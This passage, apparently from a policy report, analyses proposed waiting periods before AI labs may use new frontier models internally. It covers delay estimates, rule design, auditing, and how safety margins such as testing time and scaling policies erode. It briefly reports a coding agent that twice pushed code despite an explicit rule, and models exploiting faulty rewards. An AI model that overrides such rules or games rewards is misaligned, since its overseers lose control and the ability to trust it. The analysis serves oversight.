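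Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is so short because research continues during the wait. The developer's staff can still use the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind the new one. If Anthropic finished a model on 1 March and could not use it for research until 30 April, its researchers would spend those 60 days working with the previous model. They would lose the new model's advantage over the previous one but keep everything else, including their computers and skills.

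The faster AI progresses, the further a 60-day-old model falls behind the newest one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the older model can handle tasks about 71 percent as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every month, the figure is about 25 percent. A fixed wait would therefore slow research little at first and more once AI was improving quickly.

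The effects also accumulate from one generation to the next. Researchers with a weaker assistant take longer to build the next model, which then has to wait in turn, so the total delay can be longer than the wait itself. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 14-day wait adds about 2.6 days of delay, and each day of a 60-day wait adds about 2.1.

The AI Futures Project published its own estimates a day earlier, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait that lasted throughout the period of rapid progress would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians, and the range of possible outcomes is wide.

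The 60-to-90-day figures rest on the assumptions that the rule would start in January 2027 and would cover every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. No such law is in force or close to passing, and Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could use a series of small improvements without waiting, the delay would be shorter.

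The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same underlying model, so they do not confirm each other. The model depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which researchers have only begun to measure. Daily Maverick points out that there is no evidence yet of a self-sustaining cycle of AI improving itself, and that the forecasters are a small group whose models may well be wrong. If AI contributes less to research than the forecasters assume, waiting would delay progress less, but there would also be less acceleration to control.

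Amodei argued in his first essay on the subject that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals would not delay them that long. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, their 60-day result implies that a one-year delay would require waiting about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher, since each additional day of waiting seems to add less delay. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could be used in AI research.

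Anthropic's postponement of pretraining achieves very little by this measure. Lifland reports that a six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic said it postponed pretraining to improve security and alignment, and six weeks may be enough for useful work on both.

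### Is the delay worth its cost?

Some critics think the proposed waits are far too short. The AI Futures Project welcomes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one, along with limits on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. It believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, attacks Anthropic's 14-day wait. He makes what he calls an optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would then delay development by 84 days, but only if all research stopped during each wait.

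The main objection to a large margin is that the United States could lose its lead over China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts". If Chinese developers kept their pace, a four-month delay would cut a six-month lead to two months, and a one-year delay would put China ahead. This is why the AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown long enough to make the risk very small would probably require an agreement with China.

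If American companies slowed down, however, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a finding by the research group Epoch that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. It adds two months because American companies often wait longer to release their best models. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's advantage in computing power alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap would probably stay about the same.

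That argument is stronger for a delay in public release than for the wait Amodei proposes. His rule would keep a new model out of research but would not by itself keep it from customers, so Chinese developers could go on copying it. ChinaTalk treats limits on the use of AI in AI research as a separate case, and expects them to shrink the US lead but not eliminate it. The author estimates that lead at about nine months, so a four-month delay would leave about five even if China did not slow down. Better protection against distillation would help preserve the rest. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new safeguards have reduced the amount of data that copiers obtain by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

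Even a larger lead might not settle the question politically. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the country would need before it could slow down, and nobody gave a clear answer. She argues that fear of losing the race leads people to overreact to selective evidence of Chinese progress. If she is right, a waiting period that depends on a comfortable lead may never begin. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying in advance the required lead and how they would measure it.

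A more immediate drawback is losing ground to other American companies. While Anthropic held back its new frontier models, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said pausing the training of most of its capable models in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not fall behind. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI had already said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours.

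This cost is hard to estimate. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later said this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. In October the company warned prospective investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the six-week delay made headlines. The post takes this as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a cost, but acknowledges that index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic also kept selling its existing products during the delay, so the delay is weak evidence of what a legally required wait of 60 or 90 days would cost.

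A legally required wait would burden all the American companies it covers, but not equally. Since each company could keep using its previous model for research, a company with a strong older model would lose little. A newcomer whose first competitive model had just finished training would have no comparable model to use in the meantime. This gives some support to Le Pogam's complaint that the rules would protect the largest laboratories, even if they exempted companies well behind the frontier. A shorter minimum wait for a company's first frontier model would ease the burden on newcomers, but the least experienced developers' models would then get the shortest tests.

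Fist and colleagues share the worry about concentrated power and are not certain that the benefits of slowing development outweigh the drawbacks. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Once a company passed that point, they would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to wider use of existing AI. Their approach avoids unnecessary delays, but it relies heavily on recognising the dangerous point soon enough, which is difficult for the same reasons that an alarm level is hard to set. A fixed wait always delays development, but it still gives some protection when the measurements are wrong.

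Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait, which also raises Le Pogam's worry about unchecked officials. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but he would still rather let the government block a model than leave the decision to the company that profits from it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in thezvi, points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but that the results do not necessarily have consequences. An agency could address both concerns by publishing in advance which test results would extend the wait and by how many days. Officials would have less room to decide arbitrarily, and a company that found a serious fault on day 59 could not simply start using the model on day 61.

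## When does the clock start, and what does it block?

Depending on which event starts the count, a company can comply with a 14-day rule and still use a new model on the day it saves the final version. A rule also has to define the uses it blocks, the models it covers and the exemptions it allows, and each choice changes what an auditor needs to see.

annawang's proposal, posted on 11 November 2026, addresses all four. A developer could use a checkpoint inside the company only for safety testing until X calendar days after filing its hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. A legislature would set X, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Anthropic announced its own 14-day rule less than three weeks later, on different terms. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for AI research is older than both.

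### The event that starts the count

Suppose X is 14, and a developer saves checkpoints of one model on days 0, 10 and 20 and wants to use the last one for research. annawang mentions that the clock could start at the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer eventually deploys. In this example, the day-10 checkpoint is the similar one.

| The count starts from | Earliest use of the day-20 version | Days available for testing that version |
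|---|---|---|
| The first checkpoint (day 0) | Day 20 | 0 |
| The similar second checkpoint (day 10) | Day 24 | 4 |
| The final checkpoint (day 20) | Day 34 | 14 |

If the count starts from the first checkpoint, the wait ends on day 14, six days before the final version exists. Testers may have learned a lot from the two earlier versions, but nobody would have examined what the last ten days of training added. An auditor would only have to confirm when the developer saved the first checkpoint, which is fairly easy but provides little assurance about the model in use.

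Counting from the final checkpoint gives testers the full 14 days. annawang favours this approach, since each checkpoint has to complete its own wait. An auditor would need to check that the version in use matches the one the developer filed, and that nobody used it earlier.

The drawback appears when testers find a fault. If the developer repairs the model on day 30, the repaired version is a new checkpoint and has to wait until day 44, while the faulty version becomes available on day 34. A developer in a hurry would have a reason to use the faulty version for those ten days, unless the rule also barred checkpoints that had failed a test.

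If the clock counted from an earlier, similar checkpoint, a developer could make a small repair without losing the days already counted, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar. Comparing the weights would not be enough, because a little extra training can change a model's behaviour while barely altering most of its weights. An auditor would need both checkpoints, a record of the training between them, and the results of the same tests on each. Those tests could take most of the four days between day 20 and day 24.

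Under annawang's proposal, developers would save and file checkpoints throughout training, so the waits would overlap. A developer that filed one every ten days could also start using a new one every ten days. Each would come into use at 14 days old and be replaced at 24, so after the first wait, researchers would always have a fairly recent version to work with.

According to CNA, Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after it has trained the model. The end of training is hard to define, because pretraining can finish well before post-training, and a developer can keep training a model after its staff have started to use it. If a company counted from the end of pretraining, the wait could expire before the model had learned many of its most useful skills. An auditor would need a definition, agreed in advance, of which stage counts, and the log of the whole training run, including any training after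 the declared end.

Filing a hash avoids that dispute because the auditor knows the date it arrived. A developer that files late only prolongs its own wait. But filing does not prove that anyone tested the model during the wait, so the auditor would also need records of when testers had access.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would start the clock at a model's public release, which everyone can see. A company could not use the model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues this would help developers improve alignment by learning from each model in turn. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research, but sets no minimum number of days.

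Anyone can check a release date, but an auditor would have to confirm that the company had not used the model before then. The auditor would also have to compare the public model with the one researchers use, since a company can keep a copy with fewer safeguards. Both rules would make early release more attractive, because each extra day of testing would delay research use by a day. If a model was too dangerous to release, the company could not use it for research at all. Brinton's title suggests that he would accept that result.

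To check a waiting period, an auditor also needs a precise definition of first use, which should be the date a person or automated system first used the model for restricted work. Brinton reproduces a chart in which METR dated Anthropic's internal models by when most of the company's employees could use them. That date works for comparing internal models with public ones, but a small research team might have had access weeks earlier.

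### The uses that have to wait

The narrowest kind of wait blocks only the public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this unless the company also delays development and internal deployment.

A ban on internal use does not address theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even storing a powerful model could be too dangerous, because someone might steal its weights. The weights stay on the developer's computers throughout the wait, so the developer needs adequate security before training starts.

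Annawang's proposal, with X set at 14, and Anthropic's own 14-day restriction block different uses of a new model. CNA reports that Anthropic will not use a new model for research to develop its upcoming models. On the fifth day, an engineer could apparently use the model to write payroll software, but not to speed up the code that trains the next model. Annawang's proposal would prohibit both uses.

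A broad ban deprives the company of the model's help with ordinary work, but it is easier to audit. If the usage log shows the model running on day 5 for anything other than safety testing, the developer has broken the rule. Under Anthropic's narrower ban, the auditor can't tell whether the same entry shows a violation without knowing what the work was for. Much of a company's work is hard to classify. A faster system for checking software, for example, would help both the payroll team and the researchers.

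Annawang would let developers continue training a checkpoint during its wait. She considered blocking this too, but thought it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. In the example with three checkpoints, a developer that had to stop training for 14 days after each of the first two would finish 28 days later. It could avoid the delay by submitting only the final version, but then testers would not see the earlier checkpoints.

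Her other reason is what she calls an algorithmic overhang. While training is paused, researchers can keep finding better training methods. When training resumes, the developer can apply all of them at once, and the model may improve in one large jump. Testers would find that harder to follow than a series of smaller steps.

If the rule allows further training during the wait, a checkpoint could do a great deal of useful work while officially only in training, because reinforcement learning tasks can include writing software or designing experiments. If the developer kept a program that the model wrote as an exercise and used it to prepare the next model, it would have gained research help during the wait. An auditor would need to confirm that training took place and also trace where the results of training tasks went.

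### Which models have to wait

Anthropic's rule applies to each model that advances the frontier. Amodei's proposed law, in the passage Lifland quotes, would cover a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The rule annawang proposes would cover a model family as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Her version is the most precise about which model to use for comparison.

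That precision matters when a company improves its models in small steps. Suppose "substantially" means a score at least 10 percent higher on an agreed test. The last model to complete its wait scored 100, and the company then builds models scoring 104, 108 and 112. If an auditor compares each model with the one just before it, no gain exceeds 4 percent and none has to wait. Under annawang's rule, the auditor compares each model with the one that scored 100, so the third has to wait. The first two can still go into use at once, so a 10 percent threshold always lets a company gain almost 10 percent without waiting.

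"Advances the frontier" can mean surpassing the best model in the industry or the best model at one company. If Google already had a stronger model, a new Claude might not advance the industry's frontier but could still be much better than anything Anthropic's researchers had used. For a rule meant to slow self-improvement, the company's own best model is the more sensible comparison. An auditor would need the company's unreleased test results to make that comparison.

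Covering whole families stops a company from avoiding the wait by choosing a slightly weaker checkpoint. Suppose staff start using the day-0 checkpoint because it scores below the threshold, and the day-10 checkpoint then scores above it. The family is now covered, so staff would apparently have to stop using the day-0 checkpoint too, until 14 days after the company filed that checkpoint's hash. A cautious developer would file a hash for every checkpoint from the start. Annawang would also penalise a developer that claimed a model was exempt and later found it was covered, though she leaves the penalty undecided.

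To apply this rule, an auditor would need test results for every checkpoint and a record of which models came from which. Some relationships would be open to dispute. If a company trains a small model on a large one's answers, the two may share no weights, but the small model may have acquired much of the large one's skill. The rule would have to specify whether they belong to the same family.

The proposal also has a capability floor, below which no model has to wait. Developers of weak, harmless models are therefore not delayed, even when a new model greatly improves on a poor predecessor. An auditor who sees only a score below the floor can't tell whether the model is weak or was badly tested, and would need to rerun some of the tests.

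The nine-month idea uses a model's age instead. It comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 list of proposals that AI Futures Project compiled in less than a week and offered for discussion. A model that finished training on 1 March 2027 could not assist AI research until 1 December, whereas under Anthropic's rule it could start on 15 March. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest one can.

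Companies often update models after their main training, which makes a model's age harder to audit than it seems. A model might finish pretraining in January and receive new post-training every month until October. If its age runs from January, researchers could use the much-improved October version immediately. If each update resets the age, even a small repair makes the model unavailable for nine months. The auditor faces the same choice between versions as in the 14-day example, but here the choice matters far more to the company.

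elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a version based on capability. A company could use a new model for research if it was no more capable than the models the company had trained a set number of months earlier. A small, cheap model that only matched last year's best could then be used at once. A rule based on age would hold it back for no obvious benefit. Their article also describes a freeze, a fixed capability level above which no model could assist AI research, however old it was. In both cases the auditor would have to verify test scores, which are much easier to dispute than dates.

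Their comparison finds waits and freezes about as good as, or slightly worse than, a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses to make models more capable. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, because the cap would slow research immediately and the wait would help more in the long run. A cap would still limit a company that had a strong older model to work with.

### Emergencies and safety work

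A wait can be harmful if the new model is the best available remedy for a danger. In Annawang's example, a model is already causing damage and its developer has just trained a patched version that could counter it. An auditor could authorise early use of one named checkpoint for that incident only. The legislature or a standards body would then have a set number of days to confirm or revoke the decision. This deadline has to be much shorter than the wait, because a 14-day wait would already be over if the reply took 14 days. The auditor would need to see which tasks the checkpoint performed and confirm that access ended when the emergency did.

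Anthropic's exemption is much wider. According to the blog Tech Trenches, alignment, security and safety work can use a new model from the first day. The blog objects that Anthropic itself decides which work qualifies and which counts as capabilities work. There is a good case for the exemption, because the newest model may be the best tool for finding its own faults or protecting the company's systems. Without the exemption, safety researchers would have to use a weaker model to study a stronger one.

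The difficulty is that the same work can make a model both safer and more capable. Repairing a faulty reward that a model has learned to exploit makes the model more honest. It may also make the model better at the task, because the model no longer earns rewards for work it has not done. Software that filters training data can remove both instructions for making weapons and low-quality text that would have made the model less capable. Amodei lists writing such software among the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI companies have used their models for years.

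Many of these cases depend on the exact wording of the rule. Anthropic's restriction, as CNA reports it, covers research "aimed at" developing future models. A team that fixed a reward to make the model more honest would not violate that restriction, even if the next model also became more capable. Amodei's proposed law would prevent a company from using the model "to enhance the capabilities" of future frontier models. If a court interpreted that wording as applying to results, the same fix could be a violation. A rule about results is harder to evade, but it would also restrict a good deal of genuine safety research.

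To judge purpose, an auditor would need project plans from before the wait, the instructions staff gave the model, and interviews with staff. The auditor could realistically review only a sample of the work because there would be so much of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher's coding-agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and that the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000. A 14-day wait normally contains ten working days, so those two researchers would generate about $24,000 and $230,000 of use.

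Staff would also have a strong reason to interpret the exemption generously. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power. Losing only the newest model for two weeks would be a much smaller loss, since they would still have the previous one. But a team with a deadline might easily persuade itself that a borderline project was about safety.

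If a company gave access only to its safety teams, the auditor could compare the usage log with a staff list. But researchers move between teams, so membership of a safety team is weak evidence of what someone is doing in a given week. OpenAI reports that the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into that work. Records of working time also don't show what the model did, which the auditor needs to know.

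*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed record, in which a company would log every computing job with the type of work, user, model, data and computing time. One sample entry lists a file called evals.py and a collection called rl-envs-v2. The file's name suggests an evaluation, but the collection's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, which a company can use to test a model or to train one. An auditor would have to open the file and find out whether the job had changed any model's weights.

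Totals can help show an auditor where to look. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a version of the proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives an example in which a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research and 4 percent on other research. If the company relabelled one sixteenth of its capability work as other research, that category would double to 8 percent. An auditor who saw it double at the start of every wait and shrink again on day 15 would have good reason to ask questions. But an honest company might show the same pattern, since safety researchers are likely to be busiest when a new model arrives.

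Technical restrictions would leave less to judgement. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice sent changes to a shared copy of the code despite a written rule against it in capital letters. The blog compares Anthropic's 14-day rule to such an instruction and favours limits that software enforces. Anthropic could connect a new model only to approved safety projects and keep it out of the code for the next model. An auditor could inspect those permissions without judging each researcher's intentions, although a researcher could still copy useful results from one project to another.

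A rule could deal with copying by keeping whatever the new model produces out of the next model's training until the wait ends. Safety staff could still use the model freely, and an auditor could permit urgent repairs. The auditor would check compliance by comparing the code and data entering the next training run with a record of the new model's output. This is a large job, but it relies more on facts than on judgments about motives. Safety improvements would reach the next model up to two weeks later under Anthropic's rule, and up to three months later under a 90-day rule.

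## How do margins shrink without an open breach?

Safety margins come under pressure because they look wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company waits 14 days before using each of five new models, and its testers find nothing serious. It has given up 70 days with no visible benefit. A manager who suggests waiting 12 days for the sixth model can truthfully say that the last two days have never made a difference. If the sixth model causes no trouble either, the same argument will support waiting 10 days for the seventh.

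Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how safety margins shrink gradually in hazardous industries. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do the job. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it, but together they move the work closer to an accident. Multiple safeguards can hide this change, because someone can weaken one of them and see no effect. Rasmussen traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987 to decisions by people in separate departments and companies, none of whom could see how the decisions would combine. In an AI company, the testing team might accept a shorter evaluation because another team will monitor the model in use, while the monitoring team cuts its coverage because the model has passed its tests.

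Rasmussen also doubts that bigger margins are always safer. He thinks people may work more safely close to a boundary they can see than behind an excessive margin, which is "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". AI developers cannot fully follow this advice, because nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. But it suggests that a 90-day wait would come under more pressure than a 14-day one, and that an auditor should check how long the developer actually waited as well as what the rule requires.

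In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and finds a similar pattern at NASA. Engineers had known for years about the eroding seals on Challenger and the foam debris on Columbia, but each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Nobody had to hide anything, because senior reviewers relied on the project teams' own analysis and an independent safety panel inspected only occasionally. Having followed every rule also reassured staff.

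Both writers work backward from accidents, so their work cannot show how often drift does no harm. It does explain why an auditor should look for more than lies and broken rules. An AI company can shrink a margin dishonestly, for example by relabelling capability research as safety work or leaving a checkpoint off its list, but most publicly documented cases are more ordinary.

### Fewer days with the model

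The simplest way to shrink a margin is to keep the release date and give testers less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is less reliable than the documents it quotes. The figures below come from that list, except the one for Astra, which NPR reported.

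| Model and release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
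| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work; access began four weeks before release | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | System card |
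| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated; first checkpoint arrived 12 days before release | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing to 5 | None |

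These figures show no simple trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had about a week with each of two Claude models in late 2025, but only three working days with the next one. Someone could argue that testing was getting longer or shorter by choosing which rows to cite.

Also, some entries count days of access and others count days of work. OpenAI's system card lists 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR reports three weeks. These figures would agree if the 15 days were working days. Disclosure is also selective. Many models had outside testers but no published testing period, and a company that allowed only two days might prefer not to mention it.

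Only METR's access to GPT-5 could have reached the 20 business days that the European guidance and AEF-1 suggest. That access began on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. However, it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release, and METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August.

The most serious documented case is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight full working days, and it has indicated that it had less testing time than the dates suggest. According to the system card, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model without a formal assessment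 from Apollo.

Anthropic would have satisfied a rule that only required it to give Apollo access. An auditor could have confirmed that Apollo had some days of access, but Apollo reached no formal conclusion in that time. A stricter rule could require the evaluator to provide either a finding or a signed statement that it had too little time. The rule would also need to specify what the developer must do if the evaluator had too little time, because otherwise the evaluator's refusal to give a finding would not affect the release.

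None of this shows that Anthropic meant to limit Apollo's work. Training can finish late while the release date stays the same, leaving testers less time. Anthropic described the arrangements for testing Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". One late handover could be an accident, but if access starts late for several models in a row and the release date never moves, the company is treating testing time as the part of its schedule it can shorten.

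This kind of shrinkage leaves good evidence. An auditor can compare the agreed start date with the day the evaluator first ran the model successfully, and check whether the planned release date changed between those dates. The evaluator holds its own copy of much of this evidence, so the auditor does not have to rely on the developer alone.

### Testing an earlier version, or testing less thoroughly

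The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025) reported testers' concerns that OpenAI was rushing out its technology without sufficient safeguards. According to a summary on Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, who said staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the approach "reckless".

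The newspaper compared this with GPT-4, which had six months of testing. The six-month figure probably overstates how much time individual testers lost. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it released GPT-4, but miclchen found no statement of how long each expert had access. METR's two or three weeks with o3 also seem inconsistent with "just days", though both accounts could be right if other groups had less time.

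According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it went on to develop further. More days of testing would not address this criticism. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated testing had made the work more efficient.

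System cards confirm that companies give testers unfinished versions of their models. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Early testing avoids delay, but the margin shrinks when results from the earlier version replace tests on the released one.

A developer can reduce this problem by repeating some of the tests. Suppose a checkpoint completes 300,000 tasks without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. The developer trains it further and then runs the released version on 3,000 of the same tasks, again without a failure. On its own, the second result supports only a rate below 1 in 1,000. The stronger figure applies to the released version only if the extra training changed nothing important. To support its reply, OpenAI would therefore need evidence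 of what training took place after the test and how both versions performed on the same tasks.

A company can also put less effort into its tests. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse with specially adapted versions of its models, such as ones fine-tuned on biological material. This testing requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for such work, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

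Weaker tests make an alarm go off too late. In the earlier example, a developer that tested every 60 days set its alarm at 7.6 hours, against a danger level of 16 hours. It assumed that a model's real ability was 1.5 times what the tests showed. If the developer tests with less effort and the true factor is 2, a model that scores just under the alarm can already handle tasks of about 15 hours. It could reach 21 hours before the next test, passing the danger level undetected even though the developer kept to its threshold and schedule.

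A developer can reasonably drop an expensive test if a cheaper one gives the same answer. An auditor should ask to see the comparison that established this, and check whether it was made before the developer dropped the expensive test. Other useful records show which checkpoint the testers ran, how much computing power they used, and what tools and how many attempts they gave the model. If the testers use less computing power or allow fewer tools or attempts from one model to the next, while the reported conclusion stays the same, the developer should have to explain why.

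### Late tests and longer intervals

*Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes Anthropic's first review of whether it had followed its 2023 policy. The company had completed one set of evaluations three days late. ConductAtlas, a site that keeps records of companies' policies, reproduces a fuller version of the disclosure. The policy required tests every three months, and in one domain Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer. Some tests also left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

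Anthropic said that these lapses all posed minimal risk, that it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and that its models were still far enough from the danger thresholds. That is plausible, and the company deserves some credit for reporting a delay that outsiders would have struggled to discover. But it did the review itself, so readers cannot tell whether it found every lapse.

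The policy that Anthropic published with this disclosure mattered more than the delay. It extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six and replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect a model's abilities. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made these changes because testing every three months had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, and because the science was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be.

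The formula for setting an alarm level shows how much the two changes differ in size. The table uses the earlier assumptions, with abilities doubling every four months.

| Days between tests | Alarm level needed |
|---|---|
| 90 | 6.4 hours |
| 93 | 6.3 hours |
| 180 | 3.8 hours |

Finishing a test three days late hardly matters, but doubling the interval between tests requires a much lower alarm threshold. A reviewer who checked only for missed deadlines would report the late test and miss the longer interval, because the revised policy allowed six months between tests. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect on Anthropic, whose policy also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation. During rapid progress, that increase could happen well before six months had passed.

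Anthropic missed the three-month interval and did not fully test for the buffer, then relaxed both requirements in its next policy. Something similar happened among the engineers Vaughan studied, where a departure from the standard caused no harm and then became the standard. The important difference is that Anthropic announced and explained the change. An auditor could also test the explanation. If teams needed more time to test thoroughly, the tests after October 2024 should have been more thorough than those before.

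Timing also matters for the reports Anthropic now publishes under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the February 2026 version, the company publishes a Risk Report, its overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. A later version's changelog records a July 2026 revision that lets each report describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic expects this to make the reports more thorough. But just before a new report comes out, the previous one could describe the company as it was almost seven months earlier. The February version partly covers this gap by requiring a separate discussion whenever the company releases a significantly more capable model.

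### Rewriting the commitment

Some revisions change what a company promises to do when it reaches a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. Readers took this to mean the company would stop if its safeguards were not ready.

The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model either when it has a clear lead or when all the competitors with such models have strong protections. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress into one. An April revision added that the company might pause in other cases too, and by July the text read that it "would strongly consider" doing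 so, which is weaker than a promise to stop.

Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

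They also point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The 2024 version widened the exception to include cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, accepts that people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

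Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, the company did not lower any protection already in place, and they would rather it admitted its limits than retained a promise it would not honour. thezvi is harsher, complaining in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

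Legitimate revision is hard to separate from competitive pressure here because Anthropic gives competitive pressure as its reason for revising. The argument may be sound, and it is consistent with Amodei's later call for a law binding every American developer. Rasmussen's account would also predict that a company in a race would make this argument. An auditor cannot settle whether the revision was legitimate, but can report what the old version would have required in a given case and what the company did under the new one.

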